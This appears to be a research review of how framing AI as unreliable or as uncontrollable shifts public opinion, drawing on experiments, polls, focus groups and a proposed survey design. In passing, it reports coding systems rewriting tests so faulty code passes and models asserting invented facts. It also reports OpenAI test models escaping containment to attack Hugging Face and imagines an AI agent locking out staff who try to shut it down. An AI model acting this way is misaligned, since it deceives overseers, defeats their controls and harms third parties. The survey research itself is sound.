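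The Doomsday packet clearly changed opinions. The Bayes factor in favor of a change was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The drop of 0.40 is a tenth of the scale's width, so readers became noticeably but not drastically more negative.

These were before-and-after changes in only 97 people, and the safety-testing questions differed between the two surveys. Participants first rated whether testing could eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and protect people from harm, and later whether it could prevent harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. The change in questions can't explain why confidence in testing fell among Doomsday readers, because it rose in the other four groups, who answered the same two sets of questions.

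Agreement with the statements about loss of control fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were more extreme. One was that people may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI, whereas an earlier one was only that people may become too reliant on it. Agreement fell by 0.14 among Doomsday readers and by an average of 0.35 among readers of the language-model packets. The difference suggests that the warning raised fear of losing control by about 0.2 points, but Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison.

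People who read the doomsday packet did not become clearly more likely to expect AI to match doctors or teachers within 10 to 20 years. On a combined measure of whether AI will replace human work, the evidence favored no change by a factor of 7. The packet made people more negative about AI without clearly raising their opinion of its abilities. It also described AI failures, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting offensive tweets within a day of its release in 2016. Readers who became more worried may have been reacting partly to evidence that companies can't control their products.

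In the experiment, changing the wording did little, but no packet described AI as incompetent. The human-like and plain packets described the same abilities, and a packet listing many embarrassing AI errors could have had a much larger effect.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, political scientists at UC Merced and Syracuse University, came closer to varying how capable people expected AI to be. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that they surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly assigned groups each read a different date, 2026, 2030 or 2060, for the arrival of AI able to replace workers in many professions, and a control group read no date.

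In Menon and Zhang's experiment, only the group given 2060 as the date for capable AI was significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group. The group given the earliest date, 2026, was not. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found the distant date more believable. None of the dates substantially changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. The experiment was about jobs, and every group that read a date learned that capable AI was coming, so it can't show how people react to hearing that AI is weak. It does suggest that telling people capable AI is further off doesn't necessarily calm them.

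*Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) is the only study here that taught people about AI's limits and then measured their fear of it. After a lesson with ChatGPT, the 20 students saw AI as less of a threat, both in practical terms and to human identity. This fits the theory that learning about AI's limits is reassuring. But the study compared the same students before and after the lesson, and practice with an unfamiliar tool could also have calmed them. When the students described ChatGPT in their own words, the most common theme was that it was responsive and provided answers, so they hadn't simply concluded that it was useless.

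### Are AI's mistakes a sign of misalignment?

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, argues that many of AI's foolish mistakes are reasons to worry. It distinguishes a system that can't do what people want from one that has learned the wrong goal, a problem called misalignment. The post uses "goal" as shorthand for what training has rewarded and doesn't claim that the system is conscious.

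The post's main example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may aim badly, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore one and no civilian did. Better aim would fix the first problem but make the second more dangerous.

According to the post, many familiar chatbot errors resemble the hat problem. Training rewards models for guessing, because guesses are sometimes right, but not for admitting ignorance. The post cites evidence that models' internal activity differs between lying and telling the truth, and that the patterns for lying appear when models invent facts. If so, the model has some information that its answer is unreliable but gives the answer anyway. Coding systems that rewrite a test so that faulty software passes are a clearer case, because they could have left the test alone.

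One reader objected that this definition is too broad. If any departure from what people want counts as misalignment, then so does every ordinary software bug. The reader thought the concept was worth having because it described a new kind of failure, in which a machine behaves with active hostility, unlike a chatbot that makes up a citation.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every error as an early version of an AI takeover. But the drone example offers a way to separate the two kinds of failure, by asking whether more ability would fix the problem or make it worse. More ability would help a model that can't multiply large numbers, but a model that has learned to please its users may get better at flattering them as it improves. Some invented facts will fall in between, because a model with more knowledge would have less need to guess.

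Even if the argument is right about AI, audiences may not draw the same conclusion. A headline about a court ruling that a chatbot made up rarely explains what the system's training rewarded, so readers must decide whether the chatbot was weak or badly controlled. The people who mentioned Siri and hallucinations to Rethink Priorities took such failures as signs of weakness. In the hypothetical example, explaining the cause of the error should make the man less likely to lower his estimate of AI's capability and more likely to raise his estimate of the chance of losing control. A campaigner could therefore raise or lower fear with the same error, depending on whether they explain its cause, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two versions.

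## What happens to each framing as AI improves?

Arguments for regulating AI because it is unreliable can rest on claims that AI can't do something, which become false once it can, or on the complaint that nobody has to answer for AI's decisions, which can stay true however capable AI becomes. Warnings about loss of control should become more believable as AI improves. A real incident made them more believable in one set of focus groups, but national polls don't clearly show a change of opinion after it.

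### A dispute on the left

In early 2026 several writers argued over whether the American left was underestimating AI. Dan Kagan-Kans started the argument with *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay in the AI newsletter Transformer. The essay quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, all of which had described language models as programs that merely predict or rearrange words. It traces the idea to Emily Bender, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for such models in 2021 with Timnit Gebru and two others.

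Kagan-Kans accepts that language models predict the next word but denies that this makes them weak. Predicting one word is simple, but training a model to do it trillions of times, across millions of different situations, may force it to build some representation of the world. Kagan-Kans compares dismissing the models for this reason to doubting that carbon dioxide can warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide molecules absorb infrared radiation that nitrogen and oxygen let through.

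Bender herself argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn its meaning, so no improvement in what models can do would count against her. For the same reason, her argument doesn't help a regulator judge whether a model can break into a bank. According to Kagan-Kans, many people who repeat the argument don't realize that it is philosophical and think they are describing what AI can do.

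Kagan-Kans also argues that the unreliability framing can become an argument against regulation. If AI is fake, the only thing left to do is expose it or wait for the investment bubble to burst, so nobody needs to write rules for it. Kagan-Kans also finds it inconsistent when critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow warn that bosses are replacing workers with AI that can't do the work. That objection is weaker, because an employer who wrongly believes AI can do the work can still fire people.

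Brian Merchant, who wrote the book *Blood in the Machine*, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls showing that more Americans are concerned than enthusiastic about AI, to local campaigns that have stopped data centers, and to public support for the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He attributed much of this to criticism from the left about jobs, energy use and training models on artists' work without consent. He also attributed some of it to the heads of AI companies repeatedly announcing that they intend to automate everyone's job.

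Merchant and Kagan-Kans are largely talking about different things. None of the campaigns on Merchant's list depends on AI being bad at anything. The screenwriters went on strike because they thought studios could use AI to undermine their work, which is an everyday-harm framing. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Merchant said he would "definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless, and accepted that it can write code.

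Some critics have a strategic reason to avoid talking about AI's abilities. The website Aftermath, in a reply from the left, repeated Merchant's point that most of the conversation about AI serves as advertising for it. A critic who believes this may worry that calling AI powerful will help companies sell it, but that worry has no bearing on whether AI is powerful. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, the conservative columnist Ross Douthat called progressive dismissal of AI's abilities "increasingly detached from how fast the tech is moving".

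Catherine Bracy, whose organization TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, mostly sided with the critics. In *The Critics are Right*, she wrote that whether human-level AI is close "doesn't really matter" politically, because AI is already changing society. But she thinks dismissing AI is a liability, because people want to know what it will do to their children, relationships and sense of who they are, and an advocate who has called the technology unimportant can't answer them. Bracy is nearly as critical of the left's more serious arguments, and says phrases such as "algorithmic bias" don't move the average person.

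Polls support Merchant on one point. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The combined figure was 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives. YouGov reported new results in September 2026, in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

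Liberals therefore became much more afraid of AI during the years when left-wing magazines were calling it autocomplete. Perhaps few liberal voters read those magazines, or perhaps readers can think a chatbot is stupid and still fear future AI. The figures can't rule out that liberals would be even more worried if the magazines had taken AI seriously. Kagan-Kans had expected some difference between writers and voters. Alex Bores, then running for Congress in New York, told Kagan-Kans that people who approached him were worried about AI's abilities and didn't dismiss them.

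### Claims that expire

In fall 2025, *n+1* predicted that the pace of AI's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall." As Kagan-Kans pointed out, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released stronger models within weeks. A year later the forecast looked much worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

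In early 2026, Kagan-Kans quoted a passage from *The New York Review of Books* saying that chatbots rearrange fragments of earlier writing and "do not transcend them". That December, a LessWrong post by djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. A system can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Someone could still call a new proof a rearrangement of old ideas, but they could say the same of proofs by human mathematicians.

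An advocate who relied on either claim now has two problems. People who supported mandatory testing because they thought AI didn't work well have lost their reason for supporting it. Others who noticed the mistake may also trust her less on bias or privacy, even though she could well be right.

### Claims that can last

To find out whether a claim will last, it helps to ask what would make it false.

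| Claim | What would make it false | Effect of more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do a particular task | A system that does it | Refutes it |
| AI will soon stop improving | Continued improvement | Refutes it |
| AI often gives wrong answers | Much greater accuracy | Weakens it over time |
| AI repeats the prejudices in past decisions | Different training data or goals | Little, or makes it worse |
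| Nobody has to answer for AI's decisions | Laws on liability and appeals | None |
| Companies can't fully control their models | Better methods of control | May strengthen it |

An unreliability framing can use any of these claims, but only the first two make AI look weak. A campaign could drop them and still describe AI as a faulty product. Kelly Hayes used a lasting version of the framing in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, an interview with Merchant. She opened by asking about the effects of a technology that can transform society without being very good at its job. Even this question depends on AI working badly. The framing would last longer if it focused on what happens when companies put AI in charge of decisions that nobody can challenge.

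The claim about wrong answers is less straightforward, because errors can become rarer and still do more harm. The number of mistakes that reach people depends on how much they use AI and how carefully they check it:

uncaught errors = number of decisions × error rate × share of errors nobody catches

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI for 1 million decisions a year. The system is wrong 10% of the time, and staff catch 80% of the errors, so 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20,000 wrong decisions reach the public. A few years later, the system is wrong only 2% of the time, but the agency uses it for 10 million decisions a year, and staff now trust it so much that they catch only 20% of its errors. As a result, 10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 160,000 wrong decisions reach the public, eight times as many as before, although the system makes mistakes one-fifth as often.

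AI use is growing quickly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. If each user asked as many questions as before, AI's error rate would have had to fall by about 31% to keep the total number of errors the same.

The argument is weaker if human clerks would have made 500,000 mistakes in those 10 million decisions. In that case the agency has reduced mistakes by using AI, and a critic who mentions only the AI's 160,000 is misleading people. Once AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, counting its errors is no longer a good argument against using it. The stronger complaint is then about accountability, such as whether a family that wrongly loses its benefits can find out why and appeal.

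Americans seem to want human oversight of AI whether or not it is accurate. The Rutgers researchers found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. In a March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even so, 81% wanted to rely on both AI and a human, 14% on a human alone, and 3% on AI alone.

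Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the answer as a sign of distrust. People may also have reasoned that two readers will catch more problems than one, which is sensible however accurate the first reader is. Either way, they wanted a person involved even after the pollster told them to assume that AI was better. Support for human oversight may therefore last even if AI improves a great deal, although it is easier to favor oversight in a hypothetical question than to wait longer for a doctor to look at a real scan.

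The arguments that hold up as AI improves aren't necessarily the most persuasive ones. In the Maryland survey, the argument about AI's errors did better than the one about bias, although progress does less to answer complaints about bias. But the argument about errors described a real case, the program that wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. Even if newer systems are better, opponents can't truthfully deny that this harm happened. Advocates may therefore do better to describe what a particular system did to particular people than to generalize about what AI can't do.

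Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan show how critics can give up claims that become outdated as AI improves without adopting a loss-of-control framing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They think how fast AI affects society will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. The case for doing so doesn't depend on AI failing, and it gets stronger as AI improves.

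### Do people notice that AI is getting better?

Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that trust in AI's information was still low and had barely changed since April 2025. Over the same period, the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%. If AI's progress had weakened the unreliability framing in practice, people should have begun to trust its answers more.

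In March, 51% also said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. Most Americans evidently see no contradiction in thinking that AI is advancing quickly and that its answers are often wrong. People may therefore stay receptive for some time to the message that AI invents facts, even as that message becomes less accurate.

Some of that audience may not know what AI can now do. People who dislike AI have a reason to avoid it, and those who avoid it don't see its newer abilities. In the March poll, 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools. Quinnipiac also found that answers to other questions differed sharply depending on how much people felt they knew about AI.

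| How much people feel they know about AI | Hardly ever trust its information | Very concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 25% | 50% |
| A good amount | 20% | 39% |
| Just some | 25% | 35% |
| Hardly anything | 44% | 31% |

The people who felt they knew least about AI were the most likely to distrust its information and the least likely to be very concerned about it. If learning about AI caused these differences, progress and wider use would gradually make people less receptive to claims that AI is unreliable and more worried about what it might do. But we can't tell from the poll whether it did. People who follow AI closely may already have had strong feelings about it, and those who claimed to know a great deal were also the most likely to be very excited about it. Age probably doesn't explain the gap in concern, since between 35% and 39% of every generation except the oldest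 were very concerned. The question was about AI in general, so those who said they knew the most could have been worried about jobs or fake videos.

### The Engagious focus groups

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit software broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI confirmed this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

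The research firm Engagious was then looking for messages that would build support for AI safety rules. It held two rounds of focus groups, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, people turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they felt about it from moment to moment.

Engagious expected that people would take catastrophic risks more seriously if the script first acknowledged the worries they already had. The script therefore began with current problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy. It later turned to the future, when people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, or AI might threaten humans by itself. It ended with six measures that the government could take:

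- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass their own AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centers.

In the first round, people supported all six measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. They were much harder to persuade that a catastrophe was possible. As a reason to worry, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

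Warnings from AI executives are easy to distrust. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research program at the University of Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that people new to the subject can't see why anyone would build a technology they themselves think might destroy the world, and conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies at all, and 29% said they trusted them "not so much."

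For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. The firm said the change had "a sizable persuasive effect". People who would have seen an AI takeover as speculation now had a real case to consider. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. It reminded them of *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

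The focus groups also show that people can believe AI is dangerous and still differ on what they want the government to do. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, and they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures too, but one woman asked who was regulating the regulators, and some doubted that companies would obey the measures or that the government could enforce them.

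Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side of the debate, and people found most of its arguments weak. They didn't believe that AI would rapidly improve health, food production and the economy, solve its own energy problem, or serve children as an endlessly patient tutor. This suggests that doubts about AI's abilities can help advocates of regulation, because someone who thinks the promised cures are hype has less reason to accept risks for them. The same person could still believe that AI might escape its developers' control, so doubting AI's benefits doesn't have to reduce fear of its dangers.

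### How far to trust the focus groups

The improvement between the two rounds is weaker evidence than it sounds. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, so the two rounds may have attracted different kinds of people. Its published summary omits the number of participants and their dial scores. Focus groups usually have around ten people, and a few talkative or alarmed participants can change the mood of the group.

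The firm also changed several parts of the script at once. In the first round, it argued that AI is making people dumber, which failed because AI users didn't think it was making them dumber. In the second, it said instead that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The new script also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction and Hollywood, and Engagious suggests this may be why people brought up so many films. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive before they considered catastrophic risks.

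News between July and August could also have changed people's minds, though probably not news of the Hugging Face incident, since most second-round participants had not heard of it. A real example may persuade people better than an executive's warning, particularly when they distrust the executive. Nobody knows how large the effect is, how long it lasts, or whether the incident would have worked without the earlier part of the script about jobs and children.

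The focus groups also couldn't show whether the incident raised support for the six measures, because people had already supported them in the first round. The account changed what people found believable. It may also have made them care more, but a dial test doesn't measure whether someone will vote on an issue months later.

Neither script called AI incompetent, so we can't tell from the groups how an unreliability framing would have fared. An advocate could use the incident to support either framing, as evidence that the models were skilled enough to attack a real company or that OpenAI's product did something its makers had not intended. A failure like this doesn't make the system look weak. As AI improves, more of its failures may be of this kind, and advocates who use an unreliability framing could then warn about loss of control without changing their basic argument.

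### Polls before and after the incident

Before the incident, pollsters had discussed what might make voters care about AI, in a conversation published by the magazine The Argument. One feared it would take a crisis. Another recalled that ending *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, was already unpopular in polls, but that the polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

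Pollsters asked few identically worded questions both shortly before and shortly after the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, according to Booth, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives.

| Answer | March 2026 | September 2026 |
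|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 11% | 13% |

Quinnipiac called the result little changed, and the two-point drop could easily be due to chance. But the question was about daily life, and a person could become afraid that AI will escape human control without expecting it to make daily life worse. Quinnipiac's September question about threats to human survival would have been more useful, but its March poll doesn't appear to have included it.

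YouGov's question about human extinction is closer to the subject, but its baseline is from April 2023, more than three years before the Hugging Face incident. Much else happened in between, and YouGov had already found this concern rising in 2025, so the 19-point increase among liberals can't be attributed to the incident. If the incident had been the main cause, conservatives would probably have become more worried too, unless they heard less about it or took it less seriously.

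Other polls from September also show rising worry without identifying its cause. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a survey from September 18 to 21 in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of separate public warnings about AI, so people could have been reacting to those warnings, to the July incident or to both. Pew Research Center (2026) last asked its long-running question about concern and excitement between June 22 and 28, three weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack.

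The focus groups and Quinnipiac's flat result don't necessarily conflict. Engagious told every participant in the second round about the incident, which most of them had not heard of. Suppose that one in five adults nationwide had heard the story by September, and that it changed the answers of one in five of those who heard it. National opinion would then move by four percentage points. Quinnipiac's margin of error in March was 3.3 points, so chance alone could produce a difference of nearly five points between two such polls. The incident could therefore have strongly affected the people who knew about it without showing up in the national figures.

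## How should the two framings be tested against each other?

An experiment comparing the two framings would be better if it varied separately how capable and how dangerous AI seems. If one group simply read about AI's mistakes and another read about AI escaping human control, the texts would differ in both ways, and researchers couldn't tell which one explained a difference in how worried the groups became. The better experiment would need about 8,000 people to detect a small difference between the effects of two texts, and several times as many to find out whether the difference lasts.

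### Four texts and a control group

Researchers could test the two framings with a factorial design, which varies two or more features of a text independently. Each text would describe AI as either capable or error-prone, and as either dangerous or manageable. A control group would read nothing.

| | Dangerous | Manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | AI does expert work, and its developers may be unable to stop it | AI does expert work, and its developers can stop it |
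| Error-prone | AI makes basic mistakes, and its developers may be unable to prevent them | AI makes basic mistakes, and people catch them in time |

The text about capable, dangerous AI uses a loss-of-control framing. The text about error-prone, dangerous AI uses an unreliability framing close to Gary Marcus's position. The text about error-prone, manageable AI presents the comfortable skepticism that worried Casey Newton.

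Suppose the researchers ask how worried people are about losing control of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, and get these averages:

| Text | Average worry |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| Capable, dangerous | 5.0 |
| Capable, manageable | 4.4 |
| Error-prone, dangerous | 4.7 |
| Error-prone, manageable | 4.3 |

Worry averages 4.7 for the two texts about capable AI and 4.5 for the two about error-prone AI, so describing AI as error-prone lowers worry by 0.2. This is a main effect, the effect of one factor averaged over the other. Describing AI as dangerous raises worry by 0.6 in the texts about capable AI but by only 0.4 in the texts about error-prone AI. The 0.2 difference between those effects is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other.

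With these results, Newton and Marcus would both be partly right. People who read the unreliability framing would be 0.3 points less worried than those who read the loss-of-control framing, but 0.2 points more worried than those who read nothing. Without the control group, the researchers would see only the 0.3-point gap and might conclude that reading about errors had reassured people.

### Writing the texts

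The four texts should have the same length and source and be equally vivid, since stories about identifiable victims raise concern more than statistics do. All four could describe the same patient waiting for surgery in a hospital where an imagined AI agent runs the computers. In one dangerous version, the agent skillfully locks out the staff who try to shut it down. In the other, it keeps deleting the surgery schedule by mistake, and nobody can make it stop. In both, the hospital cancels the operation. In the manageable versions, staff regain control within minutes and the surgery goes ahead.

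A single story might work for reasons unrelated to its framing, such as how people feel about hospitals. The researchers could write the same four versions for ten settings, including a bank and a power company, and randomly assign each participant to one setting.

Researchers could also test for an equivalence effect by keeping even the facts identical. Using METR's figures, they could truthfully write either that the best public models complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours or that the models fail at half of them. But campaigners rarely argue this way, and Hou and colleagues concluded from their experiment that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. The stories are therefore a better basis for the main experiment.

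A pilot study should check that people who read about error-prone AI actually rate its abilities lower. If they don't, the main experiment can't show how perceived capability affects worry. The pilot won't help in choosing the sample size, however. With 100 people per text, its estimate of any effect would have a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations, almost three times the size of the effect the main experiment is designed to detect.

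### What to ask

Participants should rate AI's abilities today and in ten years separately, because someone may think current chatbots are poor and still expect their successors to be powerful. Questions about concern should name the harm, such as wrong medical advice or losing control of AI.

The policy questions should cover measures that suit different framings, such as accuracy audits, the right to sue, tests for deception, a required off switch and a pause in development. Because of the ceiling effect, the researchers should also ask people to choose which measure Congress should pass first. This would show whether an unreliability framing leads people to prefer audits to an off switch, which nobody has tested.

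The experiment should end by measuring a real action, such as signing a petition. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior. When Battiston and colleagues invited people to sign petitions about AI and jobs, only about 3% signed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, researchers would need about 5,300 people per group.

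A petition link next to the question would probably get more signatures than one on the last screen, and a separate link for each participant would show which text each signer had read. Researchers could also pay everyone a $1 bonus and let them give part of it to a group that campaigns for AI rules. More people might donate than sign a petition, and the amounts would show how much they cared.

### How many people?

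For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The energy texts that Brodeur and colleagues tested changed support for regulation by about 0.10 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small requires about 1,570 people per group.

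| What the experiment should detect | People per group | Total for five groups |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.20 between two texts | 390 | 1,960 |
| A difference of 0.10 between two texts | 1,570 | 7,850 |
| A difference of 0.05 between two texts | 6,280 | 31,400 |
| An interaction of 0.10 | 3,140 | 15,700 |

An interaction takes more readers to detect than a main effect because it is a difference between two differences. Estimating a main effect means comparing one half of the readers with the other half, while estimating an interaction takes four averages, each from a quarter of the readers, and the chance errors in all four add up. This doubles the standard error, which measures how far chance typically throws off an estimate. Halving it takes four times as many readers, so a main effect of 0.10 takes 3,140 readers in total and an interaction of 0.10 takes 12,560, not counting the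 control group.

Interactions also tend to be smaller than main effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gets its number by assuming that an interaction is half as large as the main effect. According to the blog Data Colada, if 100 people are enough to detect an effect, it takes 800 to show that a second factor weakens it by 70%. Data Colada adds that many researchers wrongly claim an interaction just because one effect is statistically significant and another isn't.

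The cost is manageable. Hou and colleagues paid at a rate of $16.50 an hour, based on New York's minimum wage. At that rate, a ten-minute survey would cost about $21,600 for 7,850 people and $43,200 for 15,700, before the recruitment company's fees.

Asking participants about AI a week before they read anything would reduce the sample needed, because the analysis could adjust for their earlier views. If answers before and after reading correlate at 0.7, the required sample falls to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of its original size, so about 8,000 people would be enough to detect the interaction.

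### How fast the effects fade

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, resurveyed participants in 18 experiments about ten days later. The experiments covered subjects such as gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. On average, 44% of the original effect remained. Effects he had expected to last, mostly from messages with new information, kept 58% of their size. Those he had expected to fade, mostly from messages that brought familiar thoughts to mind, kept 18%.

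Coppock explains the difference by treating an opinion as a weighted sum:

opinion = sum of (weight × consideration)

Suppose a woman's support for testing AI rests on two considerations. "AI makes mistakes" counts as +2 with a weight of 0.5, and "rules slow down useful products" counts as −1 with a weight of 0.4, so her support is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. A text that emphasizes AI's mistakes raises the first weight to 0.8, and her support rises to 1.2. A text about something she had never heard of, such as the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment, could also raise her support to 1.2 by adding a new consideration worth +2 with a weight of 0.3.

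Ten days later, the weight on mistakes may have fallen back to 0.6, which would put her support at 0.8. She still knows the new fact, though it may have lost some weight too. If its weight falls to 0.2, her support is 1.0.

This theory predicts that an unreliability framing will fade faster than a loss-of-control framing, at least for now. Most Americans already know that chatbots get things wrong, but fewer know that AI systems can deceive people or avoid being shut down. To test the prediction, researchers should ask participants in advance which of these facts they know.

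The theory has some support, though Coppock classified the messages himself and registered his predictions in advance for only ten of the 18 experiments. He expected a moderately lasting effect from a question that framed gun control around either public safety or individual rights, but it disappeared. Evidence about whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of its effect. Newspaper opinion pieces kept 52% of their effect after ten days and 50% after thirty, so most of the fading may happen early.

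Some framing effects last much longer than average. In *Framing politics*, Lecheler (2010) measured a news frame's effect after a day, a week and two weeks, and found it surprisingly durable. In a related study that Coppock cites, an article stressing economic benefits raised support for Bulgaria and Romania's EU membership by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.81 points of that increase remained after two weeks.

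Repeating a message slows the loss of its effect for a while. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of 2,588 people, one message about climate change kept 32% of its effect after a week, while three messages kept 83%. But three messages didn't persuade people more than one did, and the advantage in durability was gone after eight weeks, when only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded.

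A follow-up survey needs far more people than the original. If an effect of 0.10 shrinks to 44% of its size, detecting the remaining 0.044 takes about 8,100 people per group. Many participants also drop out. Only about a quarter of participants in the jobs experiment by Battiston and colleagues took the second survey, so researchers should hold back most of the payment until participants complete it.

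### When AI improves between the surveys

The follow-up could also test whether an unreliability framing becomes less persuasive as AI improves. A few weeks after the first survey, a randomly chosen half of each group would read evidence of AI progress, such as METR's findings on software tasks. The other half would read a text of the same length on an unrelated subject.

If the error-prone framing loses its effect as AI improves, evidence of progress should reduce support for safety rules among people who first read that AI was error-prone, and reduce it less among those who first read that it was capable. This difference is also an interaction, and detecting one of 0.10 would take about 3,140 returning participants in each of four subgroups, or fewer if the researchers had asked everyone about AI beforehand. They could save money by inviting back only the two groups that had read about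 dangerous AI.

People would answer right after reading about AI's progress, and the most recent message tends to have the most influence. Lecheler found that when people saw opposing news frames at different times, the last one affected their opinions more, although for one topic this happened only when the frames were more than a week apart. A third survey ten days later would help show whether people had changed their minds about AI or were repeating what they had just read.

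Opposing frames weaken each other. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in experiments that exposed people to competing frames. An experiment that shows each person only one text will therefore probably overestimate that text's effect in a public debate about AI.

Framing effects may also depend on how important the issue is. In Lecheler's experiments, news frames had no effect on opinions about welfare, an important issue at the time, but rather large effects on opinions about trade, a less important one. American voters still rank AI low among the issues they care about. If that changes, their opinions may become harder to move, and an experiment run in 2027 could overstate the effect the same texts would have in 2030.

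### Sources of bias

Participants who have just read three paragraphs about a dangerous AI system and are then asked about danger can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, and may give that answer. Coppock checked for this in one of his experiments by giving half of the participants an extra opinion piece in the follow-up. He found a negligible difference, which is reassuring but is only one test.

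Researchers can disguise the study's purpose by mixing the AI text with articles on other subjects. They can also tell a random subgroup of participants which answer the researchers expect. If that subgroup answers like everyone else, participants' guesses about the purpose probably have little influence on the results.

Online panels add another problem because people who answer surveys for money differ from the public. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific's participants are typically unrepresentative in age and education. Effects may also last longer among paid respondents. Coppock ran three experiments on both Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and a nationally representative panel.

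| Subject of the experiment | Effect left after about ten days, Mechanical Turk | Effect left after about ten days, national panel |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 49% | 12% |
| Senators' statements on spending | 60% | 21% |
| Political polarization | 22% | 28% |

The estimates are imprecise, but the first two gaps are large enough to worry about. Researchers should run at least part of the AI experiment on a randomly recruited panel and check whether the results agree.

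Removing careless participants after they have read the texts can also bias a result. Hou and colleagues dropped people who failed a reading test, which removed 38 of the 200 who read the plain text about language models but 9 of the 200 who read the human-like text about recommendation systems. The remaining groups may no longer have been alike. An attention test given before anyone reads a text avoids this, because it removes people from every group at the same rate, apart from chance.

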